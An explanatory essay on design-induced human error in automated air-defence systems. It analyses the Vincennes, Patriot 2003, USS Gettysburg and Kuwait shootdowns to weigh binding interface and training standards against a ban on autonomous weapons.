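# Design-induced error and autonomous weapons: regulate the human-machine interface or ban the weapon?

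## What is design-induced error, and how does it bear on banning autonomous weapons?

Design-induced error is a human mistake made likely by the design of the equipment, the task or the organization. The idea comes from the aviation psychology of the 1940s. It matters to the debate on autonomous weapons because investigators have found such errors behind the best-known accidents with automated weapons, including those of the US cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the US Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. People who accept these findings disagree about what states should do. Some argue that if confusing screens, thin training and overloaded crews led to the deaths, states should set binding rules for screens, training and workload, and that a ban on the weapons would not address the cause. Others answer that war will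 always recreate the hurry and overload that produce such mistakes, under any rules, so states should ban the weapons.

### The wheel and the flap

In 1943 pilots of three American warplanes, the P-47, the B-17 and the B-25, kept pulling up the wheels after landing when they meant to pull up the wing flaps. Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, an Army air base in Ohio, investigated. He saw that the two controls sat side by side and in most cases were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport the controls sat apart and worked differently, and its crews never pulled up the wheels after landing. Mechanics then attached a rubber-tired wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, and pilots of the modified aircraft stopped making the mistake. Roscoe (1997) gives this account in *The Adolescence of Engineering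 Psychology*, largely from memory and from letters with colleagues.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison with the C-47. The same air force trained both sets of crews, so it is hard to blame carelessness for a mistake that only one set made. But the comparison was not a controlled experiment, since bombers and transports fly different missions under different strain. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, agrees that the new knobs all but ended the confusion, but neither source gives accident counts from before and after the change.

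Two psychologists at Wright Field, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, then collected hundreds of such mistakes. They asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or watched someone else make. One of their two reports, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 anonymous first-hand accounts of errors in reading instruments. Fitts and Jones sorted the errors into nine kinds. The largest, at 18%, involved instruments with several pointers or a rotating dial behind a window. Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet alone made up 13% of all the errors. Another 17% were reversals, in which the pilot read an indication backwards (a left bank as a right bank, for example) and his correction made the problem worse. Pilots of every level of experience made these errors. Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should eliminate most of them, but only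 after a great deal of research into what people need from a display.

Their other report covered 460 errors in using controls. According to the passages Walsh quotes, practically all pilots, however skilled, said they sometimes made such errors, and Fitts and Jones expected better-placed and better-shaped controls to cut accidents substantially. A newspaper article of the time, headlined *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes* and apparently about the same study, reported that half the errors consisted of operating the wrong control, such as the flap instead of the landing gear.

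These collections show which mistakes happen and what the equipment looked like when they did. They cannot give an error rate per flight, and the claim that redesign would remove most of the errors was a forecast. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) himself lists the method among the techniques for finding and defining problems, as distinct from controlled experiments that would settle them.

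The larger change was in who was held responsible for an accident. Fitts and Jones wrote that engineers were customarily held responsible for equipment failures, and the people in charge of selection and training for pilots' mistakes. That left nobody responsible when a cockpit worked as its makers intended but still led the pilot to reach for the wrong lever. *Lectures on Men and Machines* (Chapanis, Garner and colleagues, 1947) described the new approach to a class of naval engineers. Previously, the services had taken the aircraft as given and looked for men who could fly it. That worked while there were few aircraft, but once the services needed large numbers of pilots, they could no longer be so selective, and designers had to start from the ordinary man. By July 1967 the phrase was in official use, in the title of the US Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error*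 (1967).

### Negligence, malfunction and the cases in between

A design-induced error is a mistake that the design of equipment leads a competent person to make. It can happen without a malfunction, which is a failure of the equipment to do what its makers built it to do, or negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a competent colleague would have taken. For example, a trained and attentive pilot may raise the landing gear by mistake even though the switch works. A rough test is to imagine other competent people using the same panel. If many of them would sooner or later make the same mistake, the panel is a better place to look for the cause than the person. A pilots' textbook from the Aircraft Technical Book Company makes this distinction by sorting errors into design-induced errors and operator-induced errors, or "pure pilot error".

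A malfunction and a design flaw can both contribute to a real accident. In 9% of the instrument errors that Fitts and Jones collected, the pilot trusted a dead or faulty instrument. Nothing on the panel showed that it had failed, and the two psychologists called for research into better ways of marking a dead instrument.

Operator error and poor design are even harder to separate in some car accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, which most people would call negligence. But after examining nearly a thousand Autopilot crashes, the US road safety regulator also faulted the design for failing to keep drivers engaged, and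 spoke of "foreseeable driver misuse". Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks. Four months later the regulator opened a new investigation, which also covered the update. So a finding of design-induced error does not clear the operator or guarantee that the next design will work.

### One crew, two modes

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to an overview of the UN talks by the news outlet A News. An autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence, and a drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely does not count as one.

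The human-machine interface is the set of displays, alarms and controls through which an operator understands and directs the weapon. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes two main uses of the interface in keeping a weapon under control. The operator can watch what the system is doing, and she can override it or switch it off. When the weapon is far away, the interface may be her only contact with it.

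The engagement mode determines whether the weapon fires when the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode a human must approve each engagement, while in automatic mode the weapon fires unless a human intervenes.

Suppose a crew is guarding an airfield with a missile battery when the radar picks up an object descending fast towards the runway. The software compares the object's speed, height and course with stored profiles, displays the symbol for an incoming missile, and starts a countdown to the last moment an interceptor could reach it. In semi-automatic mode, the launcher fires only if the operator presses a key. Before deciding, she can study the track, check whether the object returns the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send, and call the neighbouring unit. If she does nothing, no interceptor launches, and if the object is a missile, it will hit the airfield.

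In automatic mode, she may see the same symbol and countdown, but the launcher fires when the countdown ends unless she presses a key to stop it. If the object is a friendly jet and she does nothing, the pilot dies.

Suppose this battery has a bad interface that shows the mode as one small word in a corner of the screen. The last shift changed the mode to automatic, but the operator believes it is semi-automatic. She doubts the track, so she carefully waits for more information, and the battery launches the interceptor because she hasn't stopped it. She was not negligent and nothing broke. Her error is like that of the pilot who confused the wheel and flap controls in 1943, except that she made it by waiting rather than by moving a control.

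The example also shows that whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on its mode. The battery is an autonomous weapon in automatic mode, but probably not in semi-automatic mode. Puscas describes a system that finds a target and leaves the decision to a human as "not autonomous per se", whatever learning software it runs. One switch on the console can therefore determine whether a treaty would cover the same launcher and radar. A treaty could avoid this by covering any weapon that can work in automatic mode, but it would then cover batteries whose crews never use that mode.

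### Automation bias

A good screen and the right mode do not help much if the operator has stopped checking. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong instruction, for example by approving the shot because the screen shows a missile, although the radio reply identifies the track as friendly. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the automation gave her no alert, for example by letting the countdown run in automatic mode when nothing on the screen marks the track as doubtful.

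The bias comes from the user, the technical design and the organization, and time pressure, workload and stress can make it worse. A standard against design-induced error therefore has to cover training and staffing as well as the interface. Kahn and colleagues consider the problem manageable and recommend qualification standards for users, consistent interface design and regular review of procedures. They also conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, so both supporters of regulation and supporters of a ban can cite their work.

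*The ironies of human factors* (2025) lists training, design and automation as the remedies Fitts proposed from the start for making people perform more reliably. Automation relieved people of tasks they did badly, but it left them to watch the machine, and people are poor at keeping watch, as Roscoe remarks.

A formula in Fitts helps to show what is lost when the watcher merely follows. If the human and the machine err independently, their errors combine as squares:

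$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_m^2$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the typical size of the human's error, $\sigma_m$ that of the machine's, and $\sigma_T$ that of the whole system. In Fitts's example the machine contributes an error of 10 and the human one of 50. The total is about 51, so a perfect machine would improve the system by only 2%. This was his case for working on the human side. But the formula holds only while the two errors are unrelated. If they are correlated, with a coefficient $r$, the total gains another term:

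$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_m^2 + 2r\,\sigma_h\,\sigma_m$$

With full correlation, the total in the example rises to 60. An operator who adopts the machine's mistakes raises $r$. The mathematics suits errors that have a size, such as a miss distance, better than errors of identification, such as mistaking a jet for a missile. In both cases, though, a human check is most useful when the human can be right while the machine is wrong.

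Lessons from old cockpits partly carry over to such consoles. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) used adapted versions of the 1947 questions to study errors in flying, driving and computer use. Drivers and computer users made very similar control errors, and the categories for these transferred fairly well, but those for misreading instruments transferred less well. Reaching for the wrong control seems to be a general human habit, while reading errors depend more on the particular display, so a weapon's screen would need its own research.

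### What "regulate" and "ban" can mean

A design standard here means a binding requirement on interface, workload, training or engagement modes that a weapon must meet before a military may field it. For the imagined battery, it might require a mode display that nobody can overlook, a stop key well away from the firing key, a minimum crew and a set number of hours of practice with false alarms. It might also allow automatic mode only against incoming missiles and for short periods. The maker would have to build the console to the standard, and the commander would have to staff it, train the crew and use only the permitted modes.

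A ban prohibits fielding a class of autonomous weapons, however good their interfaces are. A total ban would cover every weapon that meets the definition, including the battery in automatic mode, even if it only shot at missiles. A narrower ban would cover only some classes, such as weapons that target people, and would still allow the battery.

A treaty could also combine a ban with regulation. Under this two-tier approach, it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A News reports that the international coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. States have not yet agreed on dedicated treaty rules of either kind, although the existing law of armed conflict applies to these weapons.

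Some rules are both design standards and bans. A rule that prohibits automatic mode against crewed aircraft regulates a console setting, but it also in effect bans autonomous weapons for use against those aircraft.

Design-induced error bears directly on the part of the case for a ban that rests on accidents. That part is weaker if better consoles and better-trained crews would prevent most wrongful shootdowns, and stronger if combat asks more of the crew than any console can make up for. Chapanis and colleagues, founders of the field, told their naval audience that even the simplest human reaction takes about a fifth of a second, and then added, "Machines that demand super-human performance will fail". They meant this as advice to designers, but an opponent of autonomous weapons can read it as a limit on what design can do.

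Other arguments for a ban do not depend on operator error. A News reports that the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, worries about who would be accountable, and warns that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals. Even a perfect interface would not resolve these concerns. But a ban would leave semi-automatic weapons in service, and an operator with seconds to decide and a misleading symbol on her screen can approve the wrong target in that mode too. Only a rule about the operator's screen, training or workload would address that mistake.

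## What caused the best-known shootdowns by automated air defences?

The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though a person had to decide whether to fire. The Patriot batteries that destroyed two friendly jets in 2003 come closer to what people fear from autonomous weapons, but a human order also came just before the second loss. Whether a design standard or a ban is the better response to these cases, and to two more recent ones in the Middle East, depends on what went wrong and which rule would have saved the aircraft.

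### The Vincennes, 1988

In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking aircraft and missiles and guiding interceptors to them. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and had identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew instead reported a descending military aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire.

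Radar can measure a climb, so its recordings can prove the crew wrong about the descent. The part of that finding about the aircraft being civilian is less firm, because identity is more of a judgement. Kahn and colleagues describe Aegis as labelling tracks with identities such as friend, unknown or hostile, based on position, speed, course and the reply to IFF (identification friend or foe, the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer). The crew overlooked a correct answer if the screen plainly labelled Flight 655 as civilian, but if the system only held data from which an expert could have worked that out, the design left a hard inference to people who had no time to make it.

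Wills, an analyst, told the American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio reporting project, that the people at the display thought they were watching an F-14 fighter descend to attack their ship. He said that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive", but neither he nor Kahn and colleagues explain what on the screen deceived the crew.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. People who expect a diving fighter may see one even on a clear display. But the mistake also resembles the reversals that Fitts and Jones collected in 1947, which would suggest that the display caused it. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how the console showed a change of height and whether other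 crews misread it in calmer conditions.

An interface rule would have a fair chance of preventing this error. The word "climbing" next to the track on the display would have directly contradicted the crew's report. A workload rule might also have helped, for example by keeping a few sailors out of the surface battle to watch the air. Neither rule is certain to work on people who already believe they are under attack.

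A rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing, because Navy personnel were already making the decision. Kahn and colleagues attribute the case to a bias against automation, in which the crew failed to trust a system that was correct. If they are right, teaching crews to doubt the machine, an obvious remedy for automation bias, can also cause accidents.

### How automatic mode became normal for Patriot

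Patriot is the US Army's missile battery for defending troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of its 2003 accidents. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to study the human side of the accidents.

According to Hawley, the Army's Patriot system combined two very different kinds of control. Its semi-automatic mode developed gradually from earlier air defence systems and kept the operator involved in each engagement. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. This was reasonable for a nuclear war, but Patriot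 operates lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks.

Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence the engagement logic while leaving the rest to the computer. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, supported the view that the logic was too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual or unclear situations) to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it therefore advised crews not to use automatic mode.

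The 1991 Gulf War changed this because crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, and intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. The Army took the war as proof that the system was reliable, then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 the official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

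Hawley says he warned against this in a 1992 working paper, and that a technical specialist on the later accident investigation told him it had "predicted everything". That account comes from Hawley himself, and the laboratory published the paper only in 2005, after the accidents. Still, the reasoning does not depend on hindsight, since researchers already knew that people are bad at keeping watch and then suddenly taking over. A general who wrote to the laboratory about the accidents described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". Hawley claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur, and admits it is very weak at predicting when or how often.

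### The Tornado and the F/A-18, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after its software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The crew followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, but they were not in the habit of questioning the software's classification.

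It is less clear whether the battery that shot down the Tornado fired automatically. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Hawley says the batteries were in automatic mode when one shot down the F/A-18, so of the two aircraft, the semi-automatic account can only apply to the Tornado. But Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both losses.

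To give people more control after the Tornado shootdown, Army units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The system could still track and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted someone to check the target again before any shot.

Then electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that they should prepare to fire, but the software was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would engage the target by itself. Hawley thinks that the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy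 F/A-18 and destroyed it. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft. The two shootdowns killed three people.

This is close to a textbook design-induced error. The director understandably expected the "ready" command to prepare the launchers, but it triggered firing. The design invited confusion, as did two identical switches with different effects in a 1943 cockpit. Requiring the command was also supposed to strengthen human control, and in a sense it did, since no launcher could fire until a person acted. But nobody had made sure that the person would know the command counted as approval to fire.

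The most natural restriction would allow automatic mode only against incoming missiles and require human approval against aircraft. This rule would still have permitted automatic mode in both cases, because the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the false track as a ballistic missile. A rule that depends on the type of target works only if the machine classifies the target correctly.

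A stricter rule, requiring approval for every shot, would have prevented the misunderstanding about standby, because an order to prepare would have left the decision to fire open. But the operator would still have seen a ballistic missile on her screen, with little time to decide and years of training to believe what it showed. Hawley also considers approval for each shot impractical against large numbers of ballistic missiles. A narrower interface rule seems more promising here. The console could have displayed "automatic: will fire when ready" when the order was given, which would have added almost no delay.

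The accident supports both sides of the argument. Supporters of design standards can argue that no one had tested the improvised standby procedure with a crew, and that a standard should require such tests. But commanders invented the procedure in response to the loss of the Tornado, during a military campaign that lasted weeks, so a standard for the console as built would not have covered it. The standard would also have to govern changes made in the field, and supporters of a ban may fairly doubt that commanders under fire would wait for the tests.

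### Who got the blame, and what the Army changed

An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement, and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

Kahn and colleagues report that in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", that each contributed to the shootdowns. The board judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software unsuited to the mission. Critics also faulted the training for "rote drills". Hawley likewise writes that crews trained by drill become as unable as the software to cope with unforeseen situations.

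After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled the air campaign, forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that campaign. This strictest form of human approval prevented any more wrong shots, but no further ballistic missiles arrived, so the war didn't show whether units could get permission in time to intercept one. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is on its way.

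The Army later added oversight to its chain of decisions, used similar incidents in training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and it still moved people out of the job before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. This is the best evidence in Hawley's account that redesign is not an easy fix, because the errors continued with the same weapon after the Army had recognized the problem.

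Hawley still does not oppose highly automated weapons. He wants users to accept that the system is fallible, operators to train on difficult cases until they are experts, and developers to revise a design after seeing people use it. Much of this could go into a design standard, but a list of approved colours and button sizes would not be enough. He says there are few firm rules for fitting people and automation together, so developers mostly have to learn by testing prototypes with expert operators. At present, he adds, the main tests come too late for developers to change much. He also calls such mistakes "normal accidents", after a theory that some failures are inevitable in complex systems.

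### How often did Patriot hit the wrong target?

Accounts of friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in 2003 give different totals, partly because some include an incident in which Patriot was the target. Kahn and colleagues count three incidents, while Hawley counts two. In the extra incident, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. Both accounts agree that Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft.

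Hawley gives the total as two out of 11 "ballistic missile engagements". That description cannot be quite right, because he also says the software mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one. The figure makes more sense as two wrong engagements out of 11 of all kinds, which leaves nine against other targets. The number of missiles fired may differ from both figures, because a battery may fire more than one interceptor at a target.

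Two out of 11 engagements is 18%, which is alarming for a weapon but is weak evidence of its long-run error rate. If each engagement is treated as an independent trial, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The engagements were not really independent, because the crews shared the same doctrine, training and software, and the second accident grew out of the response to the first. The 18% also leaves out all the friendly aircraft that flew past the batteries safely, so it measures how often a shot was wrong and can't be used to estimate how dangerous it was to fly near a Patriot.

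### The Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire. Nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the Navy's heavily redacted 152-page investigation.

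The Truman's group of ships had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than expected. Commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised Justin Hodges, captain of the cruiser Gettysburg. Later, as aircraft returned, some radio messages went unanswered. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Their screens showed the two approaching jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The crew took the first for a Houthi cruise missile, and Hodges decided to fire.

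Two systems should have corrected the mistake. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening and had worked badly for weeks. The ship's IFF equipment had also failed repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that one of its faults left outdated returns on the display. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, so the lack of a friendly reply looked to them like information about the aircraft rather than a fault in their own equipment.

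Fitts and Jones found the same problem with instruments that had failed without any indication. An interface rule could require any console to show clearly when IFF has failed, and to mark a track as "not checked" rather than "unknown". That would probably have made the crew more cautious. But it would not have repaired IFF or shown them where the jets were, so they would still have had to call the carrier or wait while what looked like a cruise missile approached.

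A Navy officer told reporters from TWZ and other outlets that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had found several faults in the Aegis software. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on corrections. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and if many of them had the same defect, the defect alone does not explain why the Gettysburg fired. Its crew's preparation is the obvious other factor to examine, although the circumstances may also have mattered, because not every ship had friendly jets overhead during an attack.

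That preparation was poor. Investigators found that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. It returned to the Red Sea three days before the accident and took no part in planning the strikes. A member of the group's staff told investigators that they had to rush through their joint exercises, without a chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

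Stopping the shots was difficult too. A pilot called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the ship fired both missiles within about one minute, but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A human veto has to work within the time the weapon takes, and this one was several times too slow. A clear stop control helps only if somebody close to it has the information and authority to use it.

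The investigators held the captain chiefly responsible and found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. The investigators also wrote that he had lost his grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that the report criticized people up and down the chain of command, partly for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology.

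The official press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is narrower. It lists a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" (people on board speaking up against a bad decision) and cohesion in the group, but doesn't mention the IFF failures or the software. A reader who saw only this summary would think the accident was a purely human failure, and might miss the part that better equipment could prevent.

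The case also shows that a written standard can fail in practice. A Navy official quoted by Breaking Defense said that fleet commanders do not certify ships for deployment unless they have the people, training and equipment for the mission. Yet the admiral who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa accepted that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency. A binding rule on IFF and joint training would have helped only if it had kept the Gettysburg out of combat or limited what it could shoot at, even though the carrier needed its protection during the campaign.

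### Kuwait, 2026

Early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. A statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the region, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It did not explain the mistake and said an investigation was under way.

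At least one piloted fighter may have shot down the three US F-15s, although the phrase "air defences" suggests a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. CENTCOM declined to comment on this. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which has entries up to September 2026, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

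If a pilot shot the aircraft down, the case has little to do with automated air defences, although it would show that people without such a system also hit the wrong aircraft. If an air-defence battery did, it may resemble the Patriot cases. Until investigators publish what fired the shots and who approved them, the losses are not evidence for either a design standard or a ban.

### Did the Navy handle automation better than the Army?

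Aegis and Patriot can do much the same things. Both let operators identify each track themselves or leave it to the software, and both have a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues therefore compare the services that operate them to see what difference the organization makes.

They conclude that the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people. The two services had similar tools, but the Army made automatic mode the default and taught operators to react quickly and trust the system. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF might be faulty and told them to get other aircraft to look at a suspicious contact.

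Kahn and colleagues do not show that the Navy's approach produces fewer errors. They do not calculate error rates, and their own cases hardly support that conclusion. The Vincennes killed nearly 300 people under the Navy's approach, which favours human judgement, while the two Patriot shootdowns killed three. The passage in the Navy manual also ends with an instruction that if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". If IFF failed, a crew following that instruction would treat a friendly jet as a target. The accounts of the Gettysburg do not show that the rule still applied in 2024, but its crew made much the same inference.

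The Gettysburg fired a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison of the Army and Navy. Although the Navy has the more sceptical tradition, the ship's crew relied too much on their equipment, the kind of mistake that the comparison associates with the Army.

The Navy's error rate in the Red Sea is hard to compare with Patriot's. Dividing the Navy's two wrong engagements by the more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack it that investigators counted gives about 1%, compared with 18% for Patriot, but the number of attempted attacks is not the number of engagements by ships. The Patriot figure covers a few weeks of an invasion, while the Navy figure covers more than a year of defence at sea, against different weapons and with different numbers of friendly aircraft nearby. The two organizations also differ in far more than their attitude to automation, and with only two of them no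 one can tell which difference matters.

The Army's history is a somewhat better comparison, because the weapon stayed roughly the same. In 1984 the Army told crews to avoid automatic mode, and by 2002 it had made that mode the default. In 2003 the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire without its permission. But crews also used automatic mode in 1991 without shooting down a friendly aircraft, which shows that with so few cases, luck and circumstances can hide much of the effect of changing how the weapon is used.

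Hawley instead compares Patriot units with organizations that work reliably in dangerous conditions, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier flight decks. He says that these organizations keep people alert to small signs of trouble, and that Patriot units did not. But carriers still have accidents. In May 2025 the carrier Truman lost a jet when a wire that stops landing aircraft failed, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command listed poor maintenance, too few people and insufficient training among the causes. Good organizational habits probably reduce errors, but these cases do not show by how much, or whether a rule could produce such habits.

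### Would a ban have covered these weapons?

In each of these air-defence shootdowns that investigators have explained, a person made a decision that led to the loss. Supporters of design standards often conclude that a ban would not have covered the accidents people cite in its favour, which is mostly right but depends on how a treaty defines the weapons it bans.

A total ban on using weapons in automatic mode would have covered the battery that shot down the F/A-18, because after a person returned the launcher to ready, the system engaged without anyone approving the target. It would not have covered the Vincennes or the Gettysburg, whose captains decided to fire. To cover all three, a ban would have had to prohibit every weapon capable of automatic fire, whatever mode the crew had chosen. Navies and armies would then have lost their main defence against large numbers of missiles.

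A narrower ban on weapons that target people would have left all these systems lawful. The coalition Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and it is less clear whether that would have covered them. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that reliable supervision of such a system is in many respects too much to expect. A supporter of the ban could quote him to argue that Patriot in automatic mode was never under meaningful control. A government that owned Patriots could reply that better training would fix this, but that is what the two sides dispute.

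These cases are a biased sample. Air defences have been in service for decades, and militaries tend to investigate when they shoot down an airliner or one of their own jets. An autonomous weapon that hunted vehicles or people behind enemy lines would leave fewer friendly witnesses. A ban limited to such weapons would not have prevented the deaths in these cases, but that is no evidence that the weapons are safe.

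The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the causes described above. "Total ban" means a ban on any weapon in automatic mode, and "narrower ban" means one on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

| Case | Causes found | Would an interface, workload or mode rule probably have changed the outcome? | Would a proposed ban have covered the weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
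| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter, under extreme stress and during a surface battle | Interface: quite possibly, if the display had shown the climb plainly. Workload: perhaps. Mode: no, because the captain already decided | Total ban: no. Narrower ban: no |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's training discouraged doubt | Interface and training: probably, if they had led the crew to check. Mode: no, if the rule exempted missiles | Total ban: only if the battery was in automatic mode. Narrower ban: probably not |
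| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Interference created a false missile track, and an order to get ready released an automatic shot | Interface: probably, with a clear warning that "ready" meant "fire". Mode: only if the rule required approval even against missiles | Total ban: yes. Narrower ban: only if automatic mode ruled out meaningful control |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 faults, a crew unaware that IFF was down, little joint training and a wrong decision by the captain | Interface: probably, with a clear sign that IFF had failed. Training: probably. Mode: no | Total ban: no. Narrower ban: no |
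| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | None published; unnamed sources suspect a crewed Kuwaiti fighter | Unknown | No, if a pilot fired; otherwise unknown |

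## How does the argument for regulating interfaces run, and who disputes it?

In most of the shootdowns that investigators have explained, a clearer display or a better-prepared crew would probably have saved the aircraft. Supporters of design standards generalize from such findings and make four claims: (1) wrong engagements come mainly from interfaces, workload, training and modes; (2) designers and commanders can change these things; (3) a binding rule can make militaries change them and maintain the changes in war; and (4) the remaining harm would then be smaller than the harm under a ban.

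The accident-based case for a ban requires just as many claims. Its supporters hold that combat itself, rather than any particular console, causes the hurry and confusion behind these errors, and that no rule about consoles or crews will remove them. They must also hold that states would obey a ban and that whatever armies used instead would kill fewer people by mistake.

### What evidence the claims need

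An accident report can show that a display misled one crew. To show that displays cause most wrong engagements, researchers would also need records of correct engagements made with the same equipment under the same pressure. Experts disagree about even the most famous case, the Vincennes shootdown. Puscas attributes it to an overly complex display and a crew that trusted Aegis too much. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, blame too little trust, as do Kahn and colleagues, and that explanation calls for the opposite kind of training.

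Testing the claim that better design and training reduce errors calls for experiments in which trained crews use the old and new consoles under the same load. Researchers should count missed missiles as well as wrongful shots, because a crew could avoid wrongful shots by never firing. A 1993 experiment by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath bears on training. Heller, an international lawyer who opposes a ban, cites it in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Naval air-defence officers watched aircraft approach in six 18-minute scenarios and judged how threatening each one was. They neglected how reliable their sources were, let the order of the evidence sway them, and best remembered whatever supported their conclusion. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

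Heller concludes that training cannot cure such biases. The result is weaker evidence against interface rules than against training, because the study compared levels of experience, not displays. A screen that showed how reliable each report's source was might have helped even though experience did not.

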